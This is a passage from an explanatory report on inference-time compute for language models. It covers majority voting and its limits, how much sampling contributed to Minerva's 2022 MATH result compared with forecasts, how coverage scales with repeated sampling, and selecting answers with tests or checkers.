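The 2022 paper also helps to interpret the beam search in the MATH extrapolation. On AQuA, UL2's accuracy fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten, while voting over ordinary samples raised it from 19.7% with one sample to 25.3% with ten. The results that Hendrycks and colleagues got from GPT-2 with 20 beams are therefore a poor guide to how 20 votes would have performed, although GPT-2 was probably too weak to gain much from either method.

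### Where the gains stop

Wang and colleagues noted that five or ten samples gave most of the improvement. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated the cap, which is the accuracy a model would reach with infinitely many votes. They drew at least 80 answers to every problem from each of 11 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and identified the most common one. The table shows results for six of the models on AIME 2025, a 30-problem American competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

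| Model | One sample | Limit of voting | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 4.2 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.4% | 80.0% | 5.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 15.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 19.0 |
| Datarus-R1-14B | 37.0% | 60.0% | 23.0 |

The average gain on AIME 2025 across all 11 models is 12 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the models tested gained between 1 and 8 points. The AIME figures are coarse because one problem is worth 3.3 points. Komiyama and colleagues also left out answers their program couldn't read, which makes some of the weaker models look better than they are.

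Even so, three models with almost the same single-sample score have limits of 80%, 80% and 90%. A forecaster who knew only the single-sample scores could not account for voting by adding a fixed number of points, because the gain depends on how each model's wrong answers are distributed.

Phi-4-reasoning answered each problem 160 times, and its results on two of them closely resemble those in the two invented problems. On problem 30, only 30% of the answers were correct, but no wrong answer was as common, so voting picks the correct one. On problem 22, 28% were correct, but the most common answer was 60671, which is wrong. AIME answers don't go above 999, so a rule that discarded impossible answers would have removed 60671, and voting might then have picked the correct answer.

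Voting selects the correct answer for 25 of the 30 problems. In 20 of those, more than half of the individual samples were correct. In the other five, the correct answer had between 30% and 48% of the votes, and these five account for about half of the total gain. In a more extreme case, GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer to problem 13 was correct with just 20% of the votes.

Majority voting can get close to its limiting accuracy with few samples. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. One sample scored 47.1%, ten votes scored 61.6%, and both 50 and 100 votes scored 62.2%. The first tenfold increase in inference compute added 14.5 points and the second added 0.6. For majority voting, then, the gain per tenfold increase (g in the straight-line formula) soon falls close to zero instead of staying constant, so a forecaster who extrapolated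 from the first ten votes would greatly overestimate the gain from the next ninety.

Software can save compute by stopping early on problems where the sampled answers agree. When Komiyama and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched that of a fixed hundred. Early stopping reduces the compute needed to reach the accuracy cap of majority voting but does not raise the cap.

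Training can provide much of the benefit of voting. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained the same Qwen model on the test problems without showing it the correct answers, rewarding it when its own samples clearly favoured one answer. Single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.1% to 84.5%, and voting over 100 samples then reached only 85.6%. A single sample was nearly as good as a vote because the training had made the most common answer more common. Voting accuracy also rose far above its level before training, so the training must have done more than reinforce the answers the model already favoured. Some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

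*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the falls to noise on problems the models could already solve, but the arithmetic suggests a different cause. When the correct answer is clearly the most likely, extra votes make a wrong result less likely. They make a wrong result more likely on problems like the second invented one, where a wrong answer is slightly more likely than the correct one but the correct one often wins a small vote by chance.

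### Shared mistakes

Researchers often explain the cap by saying that errors are correlated. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes, then N votes reduce random variation only as much as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3.

Once the question is fixed, separate samples from one model are independent draws, so an unlucky token in one has no effect on another. Their errors are correlated across many questions, because if one sample gets a question wrong, the next is likely to get it wrong too. For a single question, it is more exact to say that the model's most likely answer may be wrong than that its errors are correlated.

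*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested majority voting with a Gemini model answering questions about what videos imply. A vote over three runs scored 77.4, below the 78.5 of a single ordinary call. When the model got a question wrong, it often made the same mistake in at least two of the three runs, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

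Longer reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This reduced accuracy less than it might have, because reasoning also left 2.7 times fewer problems on which a vote could change the result.

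Giving more weight to confident samples did no better than plain majority voting in two studies. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the probability the model gave each sample, adjusted for length, and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model and found none that beat plain voting after correcting for the number of comparisons. Althoubi also found that a higher log-probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong ones when reasoning was on.

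A measurement in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a paper on small models and hard science questions, suggests why confidence helps so little. The paper used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when only one next token is possible and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Over 2,560 samples, entropy averaged 0.22 across the whole trace but only 0.05 at the answer, where the median was zero. The model was as certain of its answer in samples that disagreed with the majority as in those that agreed. By the time the model writes its answer, the trace has in most cases already determined it, and the final probabilities don't show whether the trace went wrong.

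Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Komiyama and colleagues found that majority voting gives the wrong answer to AIME problem 30 with GPT-OSS-20B and the right one with Phi-4-reasoning, while the reverse holds for problem 22. A mixture of the two has a limiting accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 90.0% and 83.3% for the models separately. But on problem 15 neither model produced a correct answer, and both gave the same wrong one, 147, most often. Komiyama and colleagues also chose weights for mixtures of three models on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one, where the mixture matched or beat its best member in 64% of cases.

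An equal vote among good and bad models can do worse than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting on multiple-choice questions scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable with only a few options, but 87% is high enough to suggest that most of the models were misled by the same plausible option.

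### More votes or a better model

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested how much a competitor in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize (AIMO 3) could gain by changing the voting procedure. The competition gave each entry 50 olympiad-level problems, one H100 processor and five hours. His system ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem at temperature 1.0, let it use Python, stopped early if four answers agreed, and gave somewhat more weight to confident answers. Over 21 runs it averaged 39.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a best score of 42.

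Nitarach then tried to make the votes less alike by assigning them different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Three mixtures of strategies scored 40, 40 and 38. Runs at different temperatures scored between 37 and 40. A prompt that told the model to start by writing code scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. In more than 20 experiments, no change reliably beat the original system. Most of the experiments were run only once, and many of the differences are no larger than chance would produce.

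Changing the model had a much larger effect. With the same eight votes, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0, about eight problems fewer than the larger model. The larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much inference compute per token, since it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one uses 3.6 billion. Raising the smaller model to 32 votes lowered its score to 26, because the five hours had to cover four times as many attempts. Each attempt had less time, and Nitarach estimates that its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%.

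His explanation for why varied prompts failed is weaker than his results. He estimates the correlation between votes separately for each problem, gets 19 negative values, and concludes that sampling at a high temperature has already removed any correlation that varied prompts could reduce. But for N votes on one problem, his formula always gives −1/(N − 1) unless all the votes are correct or all are wrong. That is −0.5 for three votes and −0.143 for eight, both of which he reports. The estimates therefore can't show whether the errors were correlated. He also gives a simpler explanation, that the alternative prompts made individual attempts less accurate.

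In the study, choosing a better model helped far more than rearranging a fixed inference budget, which gained almost nothing. The study didn't test a larger budget, since every entry had the same five hours and extra votes meant shorter attempts. Nitarach also didn't run the system with a single vote, so the contribution of voting is unknown.

The competition's results fit Nitarach's view that better models have mattered more than extra votes, though the problems change each time. The 2024 winner used 48 votes per problem and solved 29 of 50, and the 2025 winner used 64 and solved 34. In 2026, Nitarach's best run solved 42 with eight votes per problem and a model he had not trained further. The top score that year was 46.

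Nitarach's model, gpt-oss-120b, could have scored higher if the system had chosen better among its answers. According to the competition's hosts, the model produces at least one correct answer in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and in 100 attempts on about 49. Nitarach puts the loss from voting at six problems, the difference between 45.5 and his average score of 39.3, though his best run fell only 3.5 short. Part of the difference arises because the hosts' figure allows 20 attempts per problem and his system made eight. The rest comes from problems on which the model found the correct answer but gave some wrong answer more often. Solving those requires a selection rule that can pick out a correct answer in the minority.

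## How much of the 2022 surprise on the MATH benchmark came from sampling

Forecasters hired to predict the best MATH score of June 2022 expected 12.7%, and Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. Majority voting added 16.7 points to Minerva's score, which is 44% of the 37.6-point forecast error. This method gives a high share for voting, because voting added so much partly as a result of Minerva's extra training, which had already improved the model. Other reasonable methods give shares between 17% and 27%.

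### The forecasts and the result

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach on the benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy, and people could enter predictions until the end of September. The best score at the time was GPT-2's 6.9%. The combined forecast was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The forecasters thought a score above 20% in 2022 was extremely unlikely. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that progress was much faster than they predicted.

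Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day of the first forecasting deadline. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022), which introduced Minerva, gives 6.9% as the best previously published score. If Google had published a day later, the forecast for that deadline would have been about six points too high. The timing doesn't excuse the forecasters, though, because their predictions for later years were also far too low.

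Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so the forecasts looked somewhat more confident than the forecasters were. Eli Lifland, a participant, complained about the limit but thought that even without it, 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. This time the software accepted any distribution. The group saw roughly a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

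Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did. When he saw their forecast of 52% for 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He suspects the typical machine-learning researcher would have guessed lower still, but his evidence is anecdotal.

The same forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They predicted a best score of 57.1% for June 2022, but the actual best was 67.5%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) attributes that score to Chinchilla with a few examples in the prompt. Chinchilla didn't vote over samples, so sampling didn't contribute to this ten-point error.

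### What training and voting each added

Lewkowycz and colleagues further trained PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. This dataset kept the formulas that web collections at the time often filtered out. For MATH, the prompt contained four worked examples, and the model wrote a solution of up to 512 tokens before its final answer. The single answers below come from greedy decoding, and the votes come from samples at temperature 0.6.

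| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 |

For the largest model, technical training added 24.8 percentage points and voting added another 16.7. Minerva would still have beaten the forecast by 20.9 points without voting. With neither, the score would have been PaLM's 8.8%, which is 3.9 points below the forecast.

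Technical training increased the largest Minerva's training compute by only about 3%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* puts the technical data at 5% of the size of PaLM's original training data, which implies that the original data had about 770 billion tokens. The largest Minerva trained on another 26 billion. A curve relating scores to training compute would predict almost no gain from a 3% increase. The 24.8 points therefore came from the kind of text the model trained on, which neither training compute nor the inference budget measures.

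Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had seen the test problems in training. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model answered correctly with large majorities, searched the training web pages for similar text and read the 250 closest documents. None of these documents contained the problems. Changing the wording or the numbers in twenty other problems caused no consistent drop in accuracy.

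Learning how MATH answers should look doesn't fully explain Minerva's improvement either. Training the smallest PaLM on MATH's practice problems raised its score from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, while training it on technical text raised it to 14.1%. Training Minerva on the same practice problems didn't improve its score.

Another model beat the forecast with a single answer per problem. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already publicly available, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it on MATH. It had none of Google's extra training, but OpenAI's training data may have contained plenty of mathematics, so this result can't separate the effect of data from that of scale.

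### Why 44% is a generous estimate for voting

Voting's 44% share of the error comes from adding technical training first and voting second. Reversing the order requires PaLM's MATH score with voting, which Lewkowycz and colleagues don't give. Voting multiplied the score of Minerva's smallest version by 1.8, which allows a rough estimate. If it had done the same for the largest PaLM model, that model's score would have risen from 8.8% to about 16%. Voting would then account for 7 points, or 19% of the error, and technical training for the rest.

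The factor of 1.8 is a guess, but voting can't help much when a model's most common answer is usually wrong, and PaLM got more than nine in ten MATH problems wrong with a single answer. On this estimate, nearly 10 of the 16.7 points that voting added came from using it on a model that had learned more mathematics than PaLM.

On GSM8K, scores are available for both PaLM and Minerva, with and without voting. PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 votes, and Minerva rose from 58.8% to 78.5% with voting. Voting added 17.9 points before technical training and 19.7 after it, so the order in which the gains from voting and training are counted hardly matters. PaLM could already solve most of these problems, which left technical training little to add.

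MATH is the benchmark on which voting contributed the smallest share of the improvement from PaLM to Minerva:

| Benchmark | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote | Share of gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 40% |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate science) | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% | 56% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 68% |
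| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% | 90% |

All scores are for the 540-billion-parameter models. The MATH share is 40% here rather than 44% because it is a share of the gain over PaLM, not of the forecast error. On MMLU-STEM, the ordinary score comes from picking the most probable option directly, while the voting score also lets the model reason in writing, so the 68% includes the effects of both voting and written reasoning.

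Suppose the Hypermind forecasters had known only the inference budget in 2021, which was 64 votes for the winning entry, and had taken 12.7% to be the score for one answer. Voting multiplied Minerva's scores by between 1.5 and 1.8, depending on the model's size. The same factors would have raised the forecast to between 19% and 23%, removing 17% to 27% of the error and leaving an error of at least 27 points.

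The choice of baseline also affects the estimate. Under slightly stricter marking, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 26.5% with greedy decoding but only 21.8% with one sample at temperature 0.6. Voting over such samples raised the score to 42.0%, a gain of 15.5 points over greedy decoding and 20.2 over a single sample. The second gain is larger because it includes correcting errors that random sampling introduces. Greedy decoding is the better baseline, since it was the standard way to get a single answer.

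### The written solutions also used inference compute

Minerva wrote out its reasoning even when it was scored on a single answer. Its limit of 512 tokens per answer was about 26 times what Hendrycks and colleagues had allowed GPT-3, so the inference budget had grown considerably before any voting.

Lewkowycz and colleagues report no MATH scores without written solutions, so it isn't possible to say how many of Minerva's 33.6 points came from them. PaLM scored 8.8 points in total, so written solutions can't have added more than that. Minerva may have gained much more from them, because it was trained on scientific papers and mathematics pages, which are full of derivations. On GSM8K, Steinhardt reads a chart in the PaLM paper as showing a gain of about 40 points from chain-of-thought prompting.

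Some of the 24.8 points credited to technical training therefore probably depended on letting the model write at length. Inference compute as a whole could account for much more of the error than voting alone, but these experiments can't measure how much.

### Scale followed the 2021 trend fairly closely

Hendrycks and colleagues' extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters was fairly accurate about what scale alone would achieve, though it was wrong about how models would reach 40%. The line through their GPT-2 results gives 10.2% when extended to 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size.

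The closeness is partly luck, because the tests differed. GPT-2 had trained on mathematics exercises and answered directly, while PaLM had no such training and wrote out a solution. Google's marking program also recognised more ways of writing a correct answer, which added about one point to Minerva's score.

GPT-3's scores make a fairer comparison, since GPT-3 also worked from examples in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only two sizes this way, which is just enough to draw a line:

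| Parameters | GPT-2 line | GPT-3 line | PaLM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 billion | 7.9% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 62.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 540 billion | 10.2% | 6.2% | 8.8% |

From the middle PaLM model to the largest, the score rose 4.7 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, faster than either line predicts. Even at that rate, reaching 50% would take almost nine more tenfold increases. PaLM's scores therefore gave little reason in early 2022 to expect that scale would soon bring a model to 50%. The trend in parameters held reasonably well, and Minerva departed from it because Google changed the training data and the inference procedure.

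### Trading model size for votes

Minerva's results also show how far voting could substitute for a larger model. The table below uses the standard approximations for compute. The training figures include the technical tokens and an assumed 770 billion tokens of original training for every model size. The inference figures assume that every answer uses its full 512 tokens, and they leave out the prompt.

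| Model and method | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per problem | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 256 votes | 4.8 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 25.4% |
| 62 billion, one answer | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 27.6% |
| 62 billion, 256 votes | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 43.4% |
| 540 billion, one answer | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 33.6% |
| 540 billion, 64 votes | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 50.3% |

With 256 votes, the smallest model came within 2.2 points of a single answer from the middle model. It used about a seventh of the training compute but 35 times as much inference compute per problem. The middle model with 256 votes beat a single answer from the largest by 9.8 points, with about an eighth of the training compute and 30 times the inference compute. Including a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, processed once per problem, would reduce the inference ratios to about 12 and 10, because the prompt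 adds the same amount of compute to one answer as to 256.

Most of those votes were unnecessary, since Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 votes gave 97% of the accuracy of a very large number on MATH. With 64 votes, the 62-billion-parameter model would score about 42%, still well above the largest model's single answer, and would use about seven times the inference compute of that answer instead of 30 times. The largest model used only 64 votes, so it would probably have gained another point or two from more.

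The comparison with the largest model overstates the benefit of voting, because Google had trained that model much less on technical text. Its technical training used 26 billion tokens, less than one pass through the data, compared with 109 billion for the middle model and 164 billion for the smallest. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model highly undertrained. Steinhardt guessed that more of this training would add around 5 points. That would raise the largest model's single-answer accuracy to about 39%, still below the middle model's accuracy with voting.

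The extra training would not have taken much compute either, since giving the largest model 109 billion technical tokens would have raised its total training compute by about a tenth. A developer would have to compare that increase with the compute needed for voting on every problem.

Training the middle model instead of the largest saves 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while 256 votes add about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per problem. The middle model with voting therefore uses less total compute until it has answered about 140 million problems. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so raising a benchmark score took far less compute with voting than with a larger model.

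The samples contained many correct answers that voting did not select. For the 62-billion-parameter model, the correct answer was the most common one on 43.4% of problems and among the five most common on 64.9%. At least one of 256 samples had the correct final answer on 84.5% of problems, but some of those samples reached it through faulty reasoning. After inspecting a selection of them, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model produced a properly reasoned solution to more than 68% of the problems. Faulty reasoning has less effect on ordinary scores from greedy decoding, where it occurred in about 8% of the model's correct answers.

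### Forecasts after Minerva

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. He listed what had made Minerva successful and estimated how many points improving each part could add. The largest gain was from a better way of choosing among samples, which he thought could easily add 8 points and might add 25. More technical training might add 5, and better reasoning traces 3 to 5. He also looked at how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen. His median forecast was 73%, close to the 74% on the public forecasting site Metaculus at the time. Hypermind's was 64.1%.

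The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast (*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, 2023). The Metaculus crowd was slightly too optimistic, with a median forecast of 76.3% and half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*).

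The 69.6% apparently also came from majority voting. Steinhardt writes that the same paper improved on majority voting by about 10 points, but that this higher score didn't count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. If so, the 19-point increase from the 2022 record to the 2023 record is the difference between two majority-voting scores. This fits Steinhardt's breakdown of the increase, which credits a larger and better-trained model, more data and training on correct step-by-step solutions, but not extra votes. Forecasters who started from Minerva's 50.3% had therefore already included the effect of voting, knowingly or not.

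A rival explanation for the better forecasts is that Minerva had taught people to expect fast progress. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, made predictions before and after news of Minerva spread. For 2024, they first gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the end assigned a 9.3% probability to the MATH result that occurred, and experts in the field assigned 21.4%.

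By the start of 2025, the best score was 94.8%, according to the resolution of a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The Hypermind forecasters had predicted 52% for the middle of that year. The Metaculus record doesn't include the number of answers the model gave to each problem, so we can't divide this larger error between training and inference as we can for Minerva.

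### What forecasters could have known in 2021

Training data mattered most, and forecasters had some evidence about it. The MATH paper showed how much mathematics exercises had helped GPT-2. A forecaster who read it closely could have asked what would happen if a large company trained a large model on much more mathematics. Nobody outside Google could have known that the company would do this within a year, or that a 3% increase in training compute would add 25 points.

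The question's rules, as quoted in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, also hinted at reasoning traces by letting a model use "scratch space" before answering. They allowed any training that didn't use the test set and set no limit on the number of samples. But the only direct test on MATH had found that writing out solutions made GPT-2 worse, so a forecaster who followed the evidence would not have expected much from reasoning traces.

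Forecasters had only incomplete evidence about sampling. The Codex results on repeated sampling came out shortly before the contest, but they relied on tests that MATH lacked, and Wang and colleagues did not publish their results on majority voting until 2022. A forecaster could have expected someone to find a way to use extra samples, but could not have expected that choosing the most common answer would be enough to raise a good model's score by half.

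Forecasters gave almost no probability to scores above 20% on MATH, which was a mistake even without knowing about Minerva's training data or majority voting. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and scores on such a benchmark can rise a lot when someone makes a serious attempt. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of the benchmark's publication.

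It isn't clear whether the Hypermind forecasters used training compute. The contest asked for probability distributions and paid for accuracy, and Lifland noted that participants said very little about their reasoning on the question pages. They could have extended a trend in scores over time, compared MATH with other benchmarks or relied on judgement. Their forecast of 12.7% was higher than either the GPT-2 or the GPT-3 line gives for a model of PaLM's size, so if they started from the trend in parameters, they must have raised their estimate to allow for other improvements.

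## Best-of-n selection and the limits set by verification

Majority voting often fails to select a correct answer that the model has produced. With the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, at least one sample was correct on 84.5% of MATH problems, but voting scored only 43.4%. Best-of-n can do better because its scoring rule can choose an answer that appears only once. It succeeds only if the model produces a correct sample and the rule selects it. Drawing more samples makes a correct one more likely, but it also adds wrong answers that the rule could choose instead.

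### Coverage on one problem

If one sample is correct with probability p, then k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 50 attempts on average. The probability that 100 samples include at least one correct answer is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. Every 34 or so additional samples halve the remaining chance of failure, so 200 samples raise the probability to about 0.98.

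Evaluators don't know p, so they draw N samples, count the correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k samples would include at least one correct sample. If one of ten samples is correct, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/10 into the formula above would give 41%. This shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

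### Why coverage grows slowly across a benchmark

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Three of their results show how far it can rise:

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Many samples | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
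| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |

SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The model has to edit the project's code, and each sample is a whole working session with software tools.

The gains are large, but they arrive slowly. If every problem had p = 0.02, coverage would be almost complete after a few hundred samples. Instead, Brown and colleagues found that a power law in the number of samples often describes the logarithm of coverage c:

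c ≈ exp(−a k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite scores in the table has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21, and gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. When coverage is high, the formula implies that the share of unsolved problems shrinks roughly as k^(−b).

For a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the unsolved share of a set of problems falls more slowly because the problems vary in difficulty. After k samples, the model has almost certainly solved problems with a per-sample success rate well above 1/k and has probably not solved those with a rate well below it. As k grows, the problems still unsolved are therefore increasingly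 hard, and their share depends on how many problems have success rates below about 1/k.

The simplest case is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over that range gives exactly 1/(k + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after nine samples and 1% after 99. More generally, suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is Cp^(b−1), where C is a constant. For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−pk), and the unsolved share is approximately

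∫ e^(−pk) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in coverage requires a density of this shape near zero.

A small b means the benchmark has many very hard problems. At b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in samples halves the unsolved share, so a benchmark with 20% unsolved after 100 samples has 10% unsolved after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. For a single problem with p = 0.02, the chance of failure falls from 13% at 100 samples to about two in a billion at 1,000.

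The exponent depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to study a benchmark that shows an interesting pattern. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an exponent measured on one benchmark will hold on another.

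### Predicting coverage from a few samples

The same explanation makes it possible to predict coverage at large sample counts from a modest number of samples. Schaeffer and colleagues count each problem's successes in those samples, fit a smooth distribution to the success rates p, and average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over that distribution for any k. A problem with no successes in N samples probably has p below about 1/N, so the fit can use the number of such problems without a value of p for each.

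In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, the method's error was about a tenth of the error from extending the coverage curve directly. The direct method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to match it. On real MATH results from the Pythia models, the two methods were compared using all the samples and gave similar exponents, so the saving in samples is less well established on real benchmarks.

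The prediction depends on problems the model has never solved. A problem with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of going unsolved in 100 samples, so it looks the same as an impossible one. Suppose 20% of problems remain unsolved after 100 samples. With a power-law tail and b = 0.3, coverage would reach 95% after 10,000 samples. If those problems are all impossible for the model, coverage would stay at 80%. The results of the first 100 samples would be nearly the same in both cases.

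Some problems appear to be impossible. None of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on CodeContests solved any problem in 10,000 attempts at each. They suspect the cause is a lack of code in the training data. Llama-3-70B never matched the reference answer to one GSM8K problem because the reference answer was wrong. The power law can also underestimate coverage. If a model has a reasonable chance of solving each problem, there is no tail of very hard ones, and coverage rises faster than any power law.

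### Checking answers with a program

Proof checkers come closest to identifying correct samples perfectly. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A user can generate thousands of attempts and keep any that passes, so coverage and accuracy are the same for problems stated in Lean.

The usual check for ordinary programs is a set of tests, each with an input and the expected output. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used tests to choose among up to millions of samples per problem. Under the limits of a programming competition, their system, AlphaCode, had access to the few example tests printed in each problem but not the hidden tests used for grading, and it could submit at most ten programs.

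AlphaCode ran every sample on the example tests and discarded the roughly 99% that failed, which would leave about 10,000 programs from a million samples. A separate model then generated more inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs on those inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups. This second stage resembles majority voting, because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones can fail in many ways.

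AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems held out of training in CodeContests, a dataset that Li and colleagues assembled. In ten simulated contests on the programming competition site Codeforces, it ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants. Selection still limited its performance. On about a tenth of problems, none of its samples passed the example tests, and on others it had to choose ten programs from thousands of candidates.

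Li and colleagues reported results as n@k, the share of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k samples. AlphaCode's main score is 10@k. Pass@k is the special case in which the system submits all its samples, so it is an upper limit on what selection can achieve.

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is a pass@250 score, meaning that Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A developer fixing a new bug may have no such tests, or may have to write them first. The model could still produce the fix, but the developer would need another way to find it among the 250 candidates.

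### Wrong programs that pass

Passing a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. Li and colleagues measured how often tests accept wrong programs by taking 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved in each dataset and reading one passing program for each:

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
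| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% |

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" added generated tests to CodeContests and removed problems that still had too few. Even then, 46% of the passing programs were wrong or too slow. Codex reached 77.5% coverage on HumanEval with 100 samples, and some of that coverage probably came from wrong programs as well.

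Repeated sampling makes such errors more serious. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in a thousand of its programs passes the tests by accident. A single attempt will almost never be wrongly counted as a success, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one false success. The formula for this chance is the same as the one for true coverage.

False acceptances also limit how much a user can trust the selected answer. Suppose the check accepts every correct sample and a fraction f of wrong ones. A sample that passes is then correct with probability

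p / (p + (1 − p)f)

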